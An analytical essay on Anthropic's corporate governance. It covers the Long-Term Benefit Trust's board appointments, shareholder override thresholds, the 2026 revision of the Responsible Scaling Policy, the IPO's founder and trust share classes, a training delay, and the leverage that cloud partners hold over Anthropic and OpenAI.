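Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it kept that promise about a year early. But by then the trustees had been entitled to a third director for 17 months, and Anthropic has not explained the delay. In the blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch looked for a reason why Kreps joined the board about eight months late and found none.

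A shortage of trustees may partly explain the delay. One of the five founding trustees left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and nobody replaced either until June 2025. The remaining three had demanding jobs elsewhere. They may also have been satisfied with the board as it was, or have struggled to find candidates who suited both them and the company. There is no evidence that Anthropic obstructed the appointments. But the Trust has less influence than its documents suggest when it leaves seats empty, and no one outside the company and its shareholders could have made the trustees hurry.

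### Who the trustees are

Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew the field of AI risk well. Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three came from charities. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, both global health charities. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, an organisation central to effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI.

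Shah is the only original trustee still serving. Matheny and Christiano left early. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy institute, joined in June 2025. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California supreme court justice. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms at the same time, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, bringing the number of trustees to four. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth.

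Shah argues that the Trust needs the new trustees because AI now affects economies, security and the balance of power between countries, and they understand those things. He did not mention that their experience also suits the job because judges and central bankers spend their careers making decisions that powerful people dislike, in institutions designed to let them do so. Bernanke and Cuéllar have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, and either could seriously embarrass the company by resigning.

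The change may also have made the Trust more socially independent of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) argues that AI safety groups rarely criticise Anthropic because they depend on its leaders for money and careers, and calls those leaders roughly the field's sole funder. Even if that is an exaggeration, a trustee recruited from AI safety would be more likely than a former central banker to have friends and donors at Anthropic.

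On a less favourable reading, the Trust has lost most of its technical knowledge of AI safety. Cuéllar has worked on AI policy and helped to lead California's working group on advanced models, but none of the four trustees of July 2026, nor any of the four directors they and their predecessors chose, has made a career of studying how AI systems fail. Narasimhan has the most relevant experience, having overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can refuse a product. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two specialists, Kolter and Christiano.

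Both readings are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the trustees' task. They don't need much technical knowledge to pick sensible directors, but they do need it to notice when those directors have accepted a weak safety argument. Dario Amodei is the person on Anthropic's board best able to judge such an argument, but his company is the one making it. The trustees can ask for information and advice, but they have to know what to ask.

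### Whether shareholders could override the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It called this power a "failsafe" but did not publish the majority required. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust might therefore be quite subordinate to investors, even if they never used the override, because trustees who knew that an unpopular decision would cost them their powers might never make one. It also argued that the secrecy was a bad sign, since publishing strong protections would have made Anthropic look good.

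AI Lab Watch then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds. Until November 2025 shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers in either of two ways:

- a simple majority within each of three groups: the founders' voting shares, the shares from the first funding round, and all other preferred shares with votes;
- 75% of all the votes in the company, leaving out the Trust's own.

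From November 2025, the first route required 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first-round shares and 75% of the other group. The second route required 85% of all votes. Non-voting preferred shares did not count for either route.

These numbers make a revolt by outside investors look difficult. Investors could not use the first route without the founders, and they could not use the second if the founders and their allies held more than a quarter of the votes, or later more than 15%. AI Lab Watch could not work out who held which shares, so nobody outside the company could be sure whether they did. The more realistic danger was that founders and investors would act together. If the trustees' directors blocked a release that Anthropic's managers wanted, they would be overruling the founders too, and the founders might have welcomed the investors' help.

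As a further safeguard, the charter required at least 75% of the board to approve such a change. This rule protected the Trust less while some of the Trust's board seats were empty. In the year after Kreps joined, the board had four members, and the three whom the Trust had not chosen made up exactly 75%. If the rule counted sitting directors, those three could have given the board's approval without him. With seven directors, the same rule would require six votes, including at least three of the Trust's four.

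A board vote of this kind is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that doesn't need the trustees' consent, at least after the trustees have chosen most of the directors. AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the Trust Agreement, a separate contract that the company had not published. Another clause in the charter seemed to forbid any reduction in the Trust's powers while its shares existed, which would contradict the amendment rule. The blog's author, who is not a lawyer, suspected that this reading was wrong.

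Several readers of the first post thought "powerless" was the wrong word. One pointed out that nearly every institution's powers have legal and political limits, and that an American president is not powerless just because Congress can override a veto. This reader would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. The charter supports this reply, since even the weaker thresholds required more than a simple majority of all shareholders.

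Another reader answered that OpenAI's board also had real legal powers in 2023, and those powers did not help it. The first reader thought Altman's dismissal might well have lasted in slightly different circumstances, because for days afterwards traders in prediction markets were far from certain that he would return. A third objected that the odds showed only how little the traders knew. If Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff was the main cause of the board's defeat, the dismissal could have failed in most of those other circumstances too.

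The dispute over secrecy is unresolved. One reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong protections, because a trust they could not overrule would alarm investors who had just watched OpenAI's crisis. The critic had also feared that shareholders might subvert the Trust through their right to enforce it, but that worry has largely gone away. The critic later reported being told that the right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, and also tentatively came to think that the override thresholds were reasonable.

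"Powerless" was too strong, then, at least on paper. The trustees' record can't show whether they feared the override, because they are not known to have opposed the shareholders on anything. The thresholds applied before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which gave the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported.

### The promise to pause

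Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous ability that a model might reach and the safeguards each level would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic committed to pause development and release if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The commitment applied whatever competitors were doing, so it amounted to a promise to hold back models even when developing or releasing them would be profitable.

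On 24 February 2026 the company withdrew it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to doing the latter alone. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some situations. One working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It doesn't apply if a less careful rival is close behind, which is the most likely situation.

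**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND study's description of the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

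The main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

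Karnofsky is right that the pledge was never legally binding, though its value lay in making a retreat embarrassing. The argument about competition is stronger, because a pause by one company of several could well achieve little, and a director who cared only about the mission might have voted for the change. But the same argument can justify almost any profitable step. OpenAI's directors could tell themselves in 2024 that an insolvent company can't pursue a mission. If Anthropic's mission requires it to stay at the frontier, its directors can always see growth as serving safety, and so never find a reason to refuse it.

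Anthropic's rules required the board to approve changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees had a right to be consulted but no veto. Anthropic has not published their advice or the directors' votes. In February the Trust had only three trustees, one of whom, Cuéllar, had served for five weeks.

With Liddell's arrival that month, the Trust had chosen three of the six directors. That was not yet a majority, but it was enough to block the change, because a proposal that gets three votes out of six fails. The change passed, and the lack of a majority is not much of an excuse. Kreps, Hastings and Liddell may have found the reasons convincing, seen no point in opposing the founders, or been too new to the subject to try. An outsider can't tell which, as in the Larkfield example.

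Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the revision among Anthropic decisions that he found hard to reconcile with the company's image. He also listed a separate compliance framework that, in his view, set no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz, who published the exchange. Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety that put it at a disadvantage. Its filters against biological weapons annoy legitimate scientists, and competitors use that in their sales pitches. It also had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought this delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

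The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence about the board, because Amodei presented it as the company's decision and credited neither the directors nor the Trust. Managers held back their own product without anyone having to overrule them, as OpenAI's managers did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a harsher attack, the MisAnthropic Statement, which more than 1,000 people have signed. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its reputation for caution to win trust while weakening its commitments and racing to build AI that improves itself. Mint reported that the signatories had also questioned the February revision, and that some want AI to slow down while others want it to speed up. The signatories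 include Oliver Hart, the economist who helped coin "amoral drift", and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI.

The charge that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment is accurate. Whether that made the world less safe depends on what Anthropic would have achieved by pausing alone, which a long list of signatures can't establish. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed.

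The revised policy also gave the Trust a new power over some of the reports on its models' risks that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report and any plans for release, then tell the board and the trustees. But if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report first. That is the argument Anthropic would most likely use to justify releasing a model it considered risky.

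The Trust's right of approval is a real change from the 2023 design, which had kept the trustees out of decisions about particular models, and it makes their lack of technical specialists more important. It is also easy to reverse. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, and under the February rules the board only had to consult the trustees before removing this right. The trustees' remaining defence would be to replace the directors they had chosen.

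## Anthropic's stock market listing: control divided between trust, founders and investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Thinking About Anthropic's Governance Structure* (LaCroix) calls the listing the largest initial public offering of all time. That June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper by legal scholars who thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, despite the investors' power to override the Trust. Over the next few months, Anthropic prepared a new share structure that gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on general matters. The founders now have considerably more power over the board than outside investors, who have very little.

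### A late addition

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which describes a company and its shares to future investors. Six more drafts followed. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts and found that the first had no founders' share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added a single Class F share, owned by Founder LLC and carrying 50.1% of the vote on general matters. On 24 September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the change.

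The founders had good reason to do this before the listing. Cloudflare's founders tried to add similar control seven years after their company went public, and The Legal 500 notes that they are now in a Delaware court over it. Anthropic's founders also had few votes of their own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, counting some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in all, roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without special voting rights, they would have had limited influence once public shareholders arrived.

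Investors have grown used to founders keeping voting control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's version is unusual because it also includes a trust. Anthropic told investors that this combination had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

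### What each class votes on

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other earlier shareholders | General matters; one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters; 50.1% in total | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board | No |
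| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. On these, the Class F share's votes adjust to stay at 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If there were 15 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would count for about 15.06 billion. If Anthropic issued another five billion Class A shares, the Class F share would count for about 20.08 billion, so new stock can't dilute the founders' majority. The arrangement lasts only as long as three of the seven founders keep a minimum number of shares, CNA reported.

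Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes. Because there are seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can tie only if someone abstains or leaves.

A listings lawyer writing in The Legal 500 would not have thought of letting public shareholders break a tie among the founders, and expects investors' advisers to ask about that rule first. The rule is fair to shareholders but odd for a safety mission. If only six founders remained and they split evenly over whether to sell the company, the decision would go to public shareholders, who have the strongest interest in the price.

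The Class F share has no claim on profits, but the people who vote it own other shares that do. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and can keep a say in the Class F vote even after giving away 98%, according to Lichtenberg. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, an average founder's holding would be worth about $21 billion, of which they would keep about $4 billion. The pledges are generous, but they still leave each founder with a large financial stake in the share price, whereas the trustees have none.

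### The seventh seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust alone elects and removes three directors. General shareholders elect another three, but in practice Founder LLC decides that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Boston 25 News reported that the founders were expected to control this committee.

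Stokel-Walker counts four of the seven seats as the Trust's, and Anthropic also says the Trust elects a majority. That is right as long as the committee agrees with the Trust about the seventh director. Before the listing, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda." His answer still fits the listed company because of the consent seat.

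Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to nominate board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the voting power over the election of directors. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic gave the Trust the power to elect most of the board to keep the company to its mission, but the resulting exemption lets a founder sit on a committee that can block the Trust's choice of director.

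Anthropic otherwise makes little use of the exemption. According to Financial Express, most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director.

The director in the seventh seat has an unusually strong position because the Trust and the committee must agree to remove them. Under Delaware law, a director normally stays in office until a successor is elected, so if the two sides disagreed on a replacement, the incumbent would probably remain. A stubborn person in this seat could be the most independent director at either OpenAI or Anthropic, although someone who needs both sides' approval to get the job is unlikely to be stubborn.

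Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, but it isn't clear what they can stop. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. If Liddell and Narasimhan wanted to halt one at Anthropic and management disagreed, the surest way would be to win a vote of the full board, which takes four of the seven directors.

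### If public shareholders want a director out

Public shareholders cannot, on their own, remove any of the three directors whom general shareholders elect. Even if every Class A share, including those the founders own, were voted for removal, the motion would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

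Four of the seven founders are enough to produce this result. They can direct the whole Class F share, and would then outvote their three co-founders and every other shareholder combined. In practice the margin would be wider, because the founders' Class A shares add roughly five percentage points if they all vote together.

Public shareholders could remove a director if the founders were deadlocked. If one founder abstained, the others split three to three, and 60% of Class A votes favoured removal, the Class F share would divide in the same proportion and the director would be removed by 60% to 40%. But neither public shareholders nor the founders could vote on removing one of the Trust's directors.

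The listing did help shareholders in one way, by cutting the stake they need to sue over a neglected public benefit from 2% of the company, or $30 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation, to $2 million. Safety campaigners could raise that much, buy the shares and sue. They would probably lose because of the safe harbour, but they might learn something about how the board made its decision.

### If the Trust wants the chief executive out

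The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms from the prospectus. They would need four of the seven directors to vote for dismissal.

The Trust can count on three votes to dismiss Dario Amodei, because it can replace any of those three directors who refuses. Both Amodeis would presumably vote against. If the seventh director sided with the Trust, Dario Amodei would lose his job by four votes to three. If the seventh director sided with him, he would keep it by the same margin, and the trustees could not replace that director without the nominating committee. Even if Dario Amodei then abstained, a three-to-three tie would not be enough to dismiss him. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, said in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority."

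The board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so four directors might be able to put different people on the nominating committee first. But that would need the seventh director's vote, and the trustees would try this only if they didn't have that vote.

They might get a fourth vote from Yasmin Razavi, an investor who holds the third seat outside the Trust's control. An investor may well want to replace a chief executive who is damaging the company. The founders could remove her afterwards, but arranging a shareholder vote takes time, so a quick vote by four directors could succeed, much as it did at OpenAI in 2023. The trustees would need to be sure of their case and of each other, and their membership has been changing. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, one of the Trust's five seats was empty again. Lichtenberg's list of trustees includes a new member, the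 Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, but no longer includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January.

### If founders and employees want to change the Trust's powers

A dismissed chief executive could contest the decision. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them.

Employees have replaced outside investors in the coalition that can do this. On paper, this looks like the Larkfield override without the investors.

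The founders can't easily change the Trust. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree. Founder LLC also needs more than a simple majority for some of its own decisions, according to Libnanews. If a change to the Trust were one of these, a two-thirds rule would require five of the seven founders to agree. A three-quarters rule would require six, so two founders could block the change.

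A charter amendment also normally starts with a board resolution. If Anthropic kept the old charter's 75% rule for changes to the Trust's powers, at least three of the Trust's four directors would have to agree to weaken the body that chose them. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, four directors are enough. The three directors whom the founders elect would then need only one more vote, and would most likely seek it from the director in the seventh seat.

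The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 900,000 shares gets nine times the votes of one who has pledged 100,000, and an employee who has pledged none gets almost no say. This favours early employees, who tend to have the most shares to pledge, and employees who want to give money away.

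This is a clever answer to a problem OpenAI had in 2023, when its staff had no vote on the board but got it replaced by threatening to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares. Anthropic has given its staff a legal part in the decision, with more weight for those who have less to gain personally. If employees thought the founders were attacking the Trust to get a risky model released, they could refuse their support.

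Still, pledging shares doesn't remove the financial incentive. The charity gets more if the price rises, and an employee who wants to fund malaria nets or AI safety research may care about that as much as about buying a house. Most employees presumably also keep some shares for themselves. The people with the most Class E votes will often have worked with the founders for years. If Dario Amodei clashed with a trustee they had never met, most of them would probably side with Amodei.

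### After most of the founders have left

The founders' power has no fixed end date. It starts to run out once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, which means at least five of the seven must leave or lose their eligibility. Anthropic takes back the Class F share 450 days later without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The whole process takes about a year and a half, and the Class E shares expire when it ends.

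The Class T share stays, so the Trust can still choose directors, and public holders of Class A shares elect the others. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, which would matter more once there were no founders above it.

Anthropic planned for investors to gain influence only slowly at that point. KSL reported that the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. In Delaware, shareholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, unless the charter allows otherwise. A new majority of Class A holders could have to wait up to three years to fill all three seats open to it.

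Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who doesn't share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This offers some protection, but the directors would owe their seats to the new holder, and a court would rarely question how they balanced the mission against profit.

### Whom the founders' share keeps out

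Anthropic says its founders protect the mission from the market. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus and warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term.

There is a good argument for this arrangement. The takeover bidder in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still hold only 49.9% of the general votes, with no say over the Trust's directors. The board therefore does not need to behave badly before a bidder appears in order to keep it away. The founders have also spread the power among seven people, while SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026, concentrated it in Elon Musk.

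But the Trust already provided much of this protection. The first draft had no founders' share, and the Trust still elected a majority of the board, so a bidder could not have bought control of the board. The Class F share gave the founders control of the remaining seats and of general shareholder votes, as well as a large say in any attempt to overrule the Trust. A bidder or an activist fund might have wanted those powers, so keeping them from the market has some value for the mission and at least as much for protecting the founders' jobs.

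When a board refuses a profitable step, it is usually rejecting a proposal from its own managers. At Anthropic, the managers and the controlling shareholders are largely the same people. Dario Amodei is chief executive, Daniela Amodei is president and Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Under the first draft, public shareholders would have elected the other three directors. A Trust that had lost confidence in the chief executive might have found allies among those directors, since investors sometimes want a chief executive replaced. Directors who depend on the founders' votes are much less likely to want that.

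Even sincere founders could push for a risky release, because they believe that commercial success serves safety. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic says in its prospectus that using AI to improve AI is central to its business and that it would lose to rivals without it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, relays a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The board may find a founder who believes this harder to refuse than an investor who openly wants the money.

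The founders might be more cautious than the Trust's directors. None of those directors is a specialist in AI safety, and several founders have worked on it for years. If a future Trust chose directors who cared mainly about revenue, the founders and staff could use their power to stop it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the related point that the structure could protect long-term research while concentrating authority in a small group whose judgments on safety matter for years. Whether that concentration of authority is good depends on who is in the group.

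But the second reading is more convincing on the board's independence. The listing left Anthropic's directors very well protected from investors but probably less able to refuse the founders than the first draft would have. That is a poor trade if the main danger comes from management, as it mostly has at OpenAI.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. An ordinary listed company might have found such a decision awkward. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model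 for research into making AI more capable.

This went further than investors had reason to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would take no step to slow down on its own except letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it wanted any other measures to apply across the industry.

Amodei announced the delay as chief executive, and training schedules are normally management's responsibility. The Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and the delay didn't need a shareholder vote. The directors may have discussed the delay, or even asked for it, but Anthropic didn't need to use any of the governance mechanisms described above. Managers held back their own work, as also happened with the Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay is decent evidence of what the founders are willing to do, but we can learn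 little from it about whether the board could make them do it.

The cost of delaying a model is hard to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.6 billion in sales. The loss could be much higher if customers switched to a rival and stayed there. Under most of its cloud contracts, Anthropic must also pay for computers whether or not it uses them, though during the delay it can still use them to serve customers and do smaller-scale research. To cover such costs, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. OpenAI had far less when its directors faced a possible demand for repayment in 2024.

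Class A holders who disliked the delay could not block it by voting. They could sell, and a lower share price would have hurt everyone at Anthropic who owned shares. But most earlier shareholders had agreed not to sell for 180 days, apart from some staged early releases, so the people free to sell were mainly those who had bought in the past two weeks. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. This episode is the strongest evidence so far for the founders' side of the argument, because a chief executive whom investors could remove would have had to think harder about announcing a delay so soon after taking their money.

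The six-week training delay probably had little effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is so short because other companies have not stopped and Anthropic's researchers are still working on smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to secure the model against theft or fix faults in its training, since neither depends on other companies slowing down.

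If the effect grew in proportion to the delay, which it may not, Anthropic would have to delay for well over a year to postpone dangerous capabilities by one month. That delay would cost far more than $1.6 billion, and the company could lose its place at the frontier, which its founders consider essential to the mission. Directors who wanted such a delay would almost certainly have to overrule the founders.

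## Microsoft, Amazon and Google: influence without board seats

Microsoft can't elect directors at OpenAI, and Amazon and Google can't at Anthropic. But they rent computers to these companies, resell their models and help finance each expansion, so they can pressure the boards through contracts. The UK's competition authority found that Microsoft did this at OpenAI over commercial questions. Amazon and Google could do the same at Anthropic, but nobody has documented either doing so.

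### How a partner can press a board it does not elect

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company whose board delayed a release, rents all its computers from one large investor. After the vote, the investor can put pressure on the board without making a threat, by taking its time to approve the extra computers Larkfield wants for next year. If Larkfield has promised to buy from nobody else, its directors can only wait. If Larkfield needs the investor's consent to work with certain other companies, the investor can withhold that too until it is satisfied with the release schedule. And if the investor holds a licence to Larkfield's technology, it can keep selling the existing models during the dispute, so it loses less than Larkfield does.

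A revenue share puts less pressure on Larkfield, which would owe less in a quarter when it sold less. The delay would cost it nothing extra, but the partner would lose income and have reason to complain. Control of the next funding round is usually the most serious threat, as it was for OpenAI's directors in 2024, when investors made their money repayable unless the company restructured.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found most of these terms when they studied confidential documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says the cloud companies held significant equity, some rights to revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". The AI companies had to spend a large part of each investment on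 the investor's cloud services, which the staff call circular spending. An investor that gets much of its money back as sales risks less than the full sum it invests, and the AI company has less money to spend freely.

The staff also found that the cloud companies could see sensitive information, including their partners' finances and customer usage. An outside director who attends a few meetings a year may well know less about the business than its main supplier does.

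The study has limits as evidence. The staff merged or anonymised much of what they learned, so readers often can't tell which company held which right, and the companies' submissions ended in September 2024. The staff mostly described what the partnerships could do, without establishing what anyone had done. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson treats the study as too quick and narrow to support much more than that description.

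### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. These details come from a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In December 2023, after Altman's return, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board. It gave up this right in July 2024.

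Microsoft said at the time that the new board had made good progress and that it no longer needed an observer. Pressure from regulators probably also influenced the decision. The CMA had been investigating since December 2023 whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and the FTC had demanded documents in January 2024. Both could easily have cited an observer in the boardroom as evidence of Microsoft's influence. Microsoft also lost little by giving up the role, because its executives were already in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers.

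After the restructuring of October 2025, Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $135 billion. WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reported that Microsoft also kept exclusive access to OpenAI's models and technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

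Six months later the two companies changed the terms again.

| Term | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Microsoft alone could host OpenAI's models | Any cloud, but products normally launch on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% of revenue until 2030, up to a cap |
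| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of what it earned selling access to OpenAI's models | None |
| If OpenAI achieves AGI | Microsoft could lose access to the technology | Microsoft keeps its licence and revenue share |

OpenAI gained the freedom to sell elsewhere, which it had badly wanted. In a leaked memo, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. In exchange, OpenAI lost the clause that let it cut Microsoft off after reaching AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company now had its licence and revenue "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". A board would have found the clause hard to use, since Microsoft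 would surely have gone to court over what counts as AGI. Microsoft's fear of it still gave OpenAI some leverage over its largest investor.

Microsoft would hurt itself if it cut OpenAI off. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). About 70% of Microsoft's AI business depends entirely on OpenAI, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). A supplier this dependent on one customer can't credibly threaten to stop serving it, but has a very strong interest in that customer's growth.

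### What Microsoft is known to have done

British merger law distinguishes between influencing a company's policy ("material influence") and deciding it ("de facto control"). Microsoft admitted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that this influence was strong but fell short of control, so it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It added that this conclusion did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

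The CMA's decision is the best public evidence of an investor partner using its power, because the CMA read internal documents from both companies. It found that Microsoft "uses this influence to seek to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives". The published version omits most of the details for confidentiality, and the remaining examples are rather limited.

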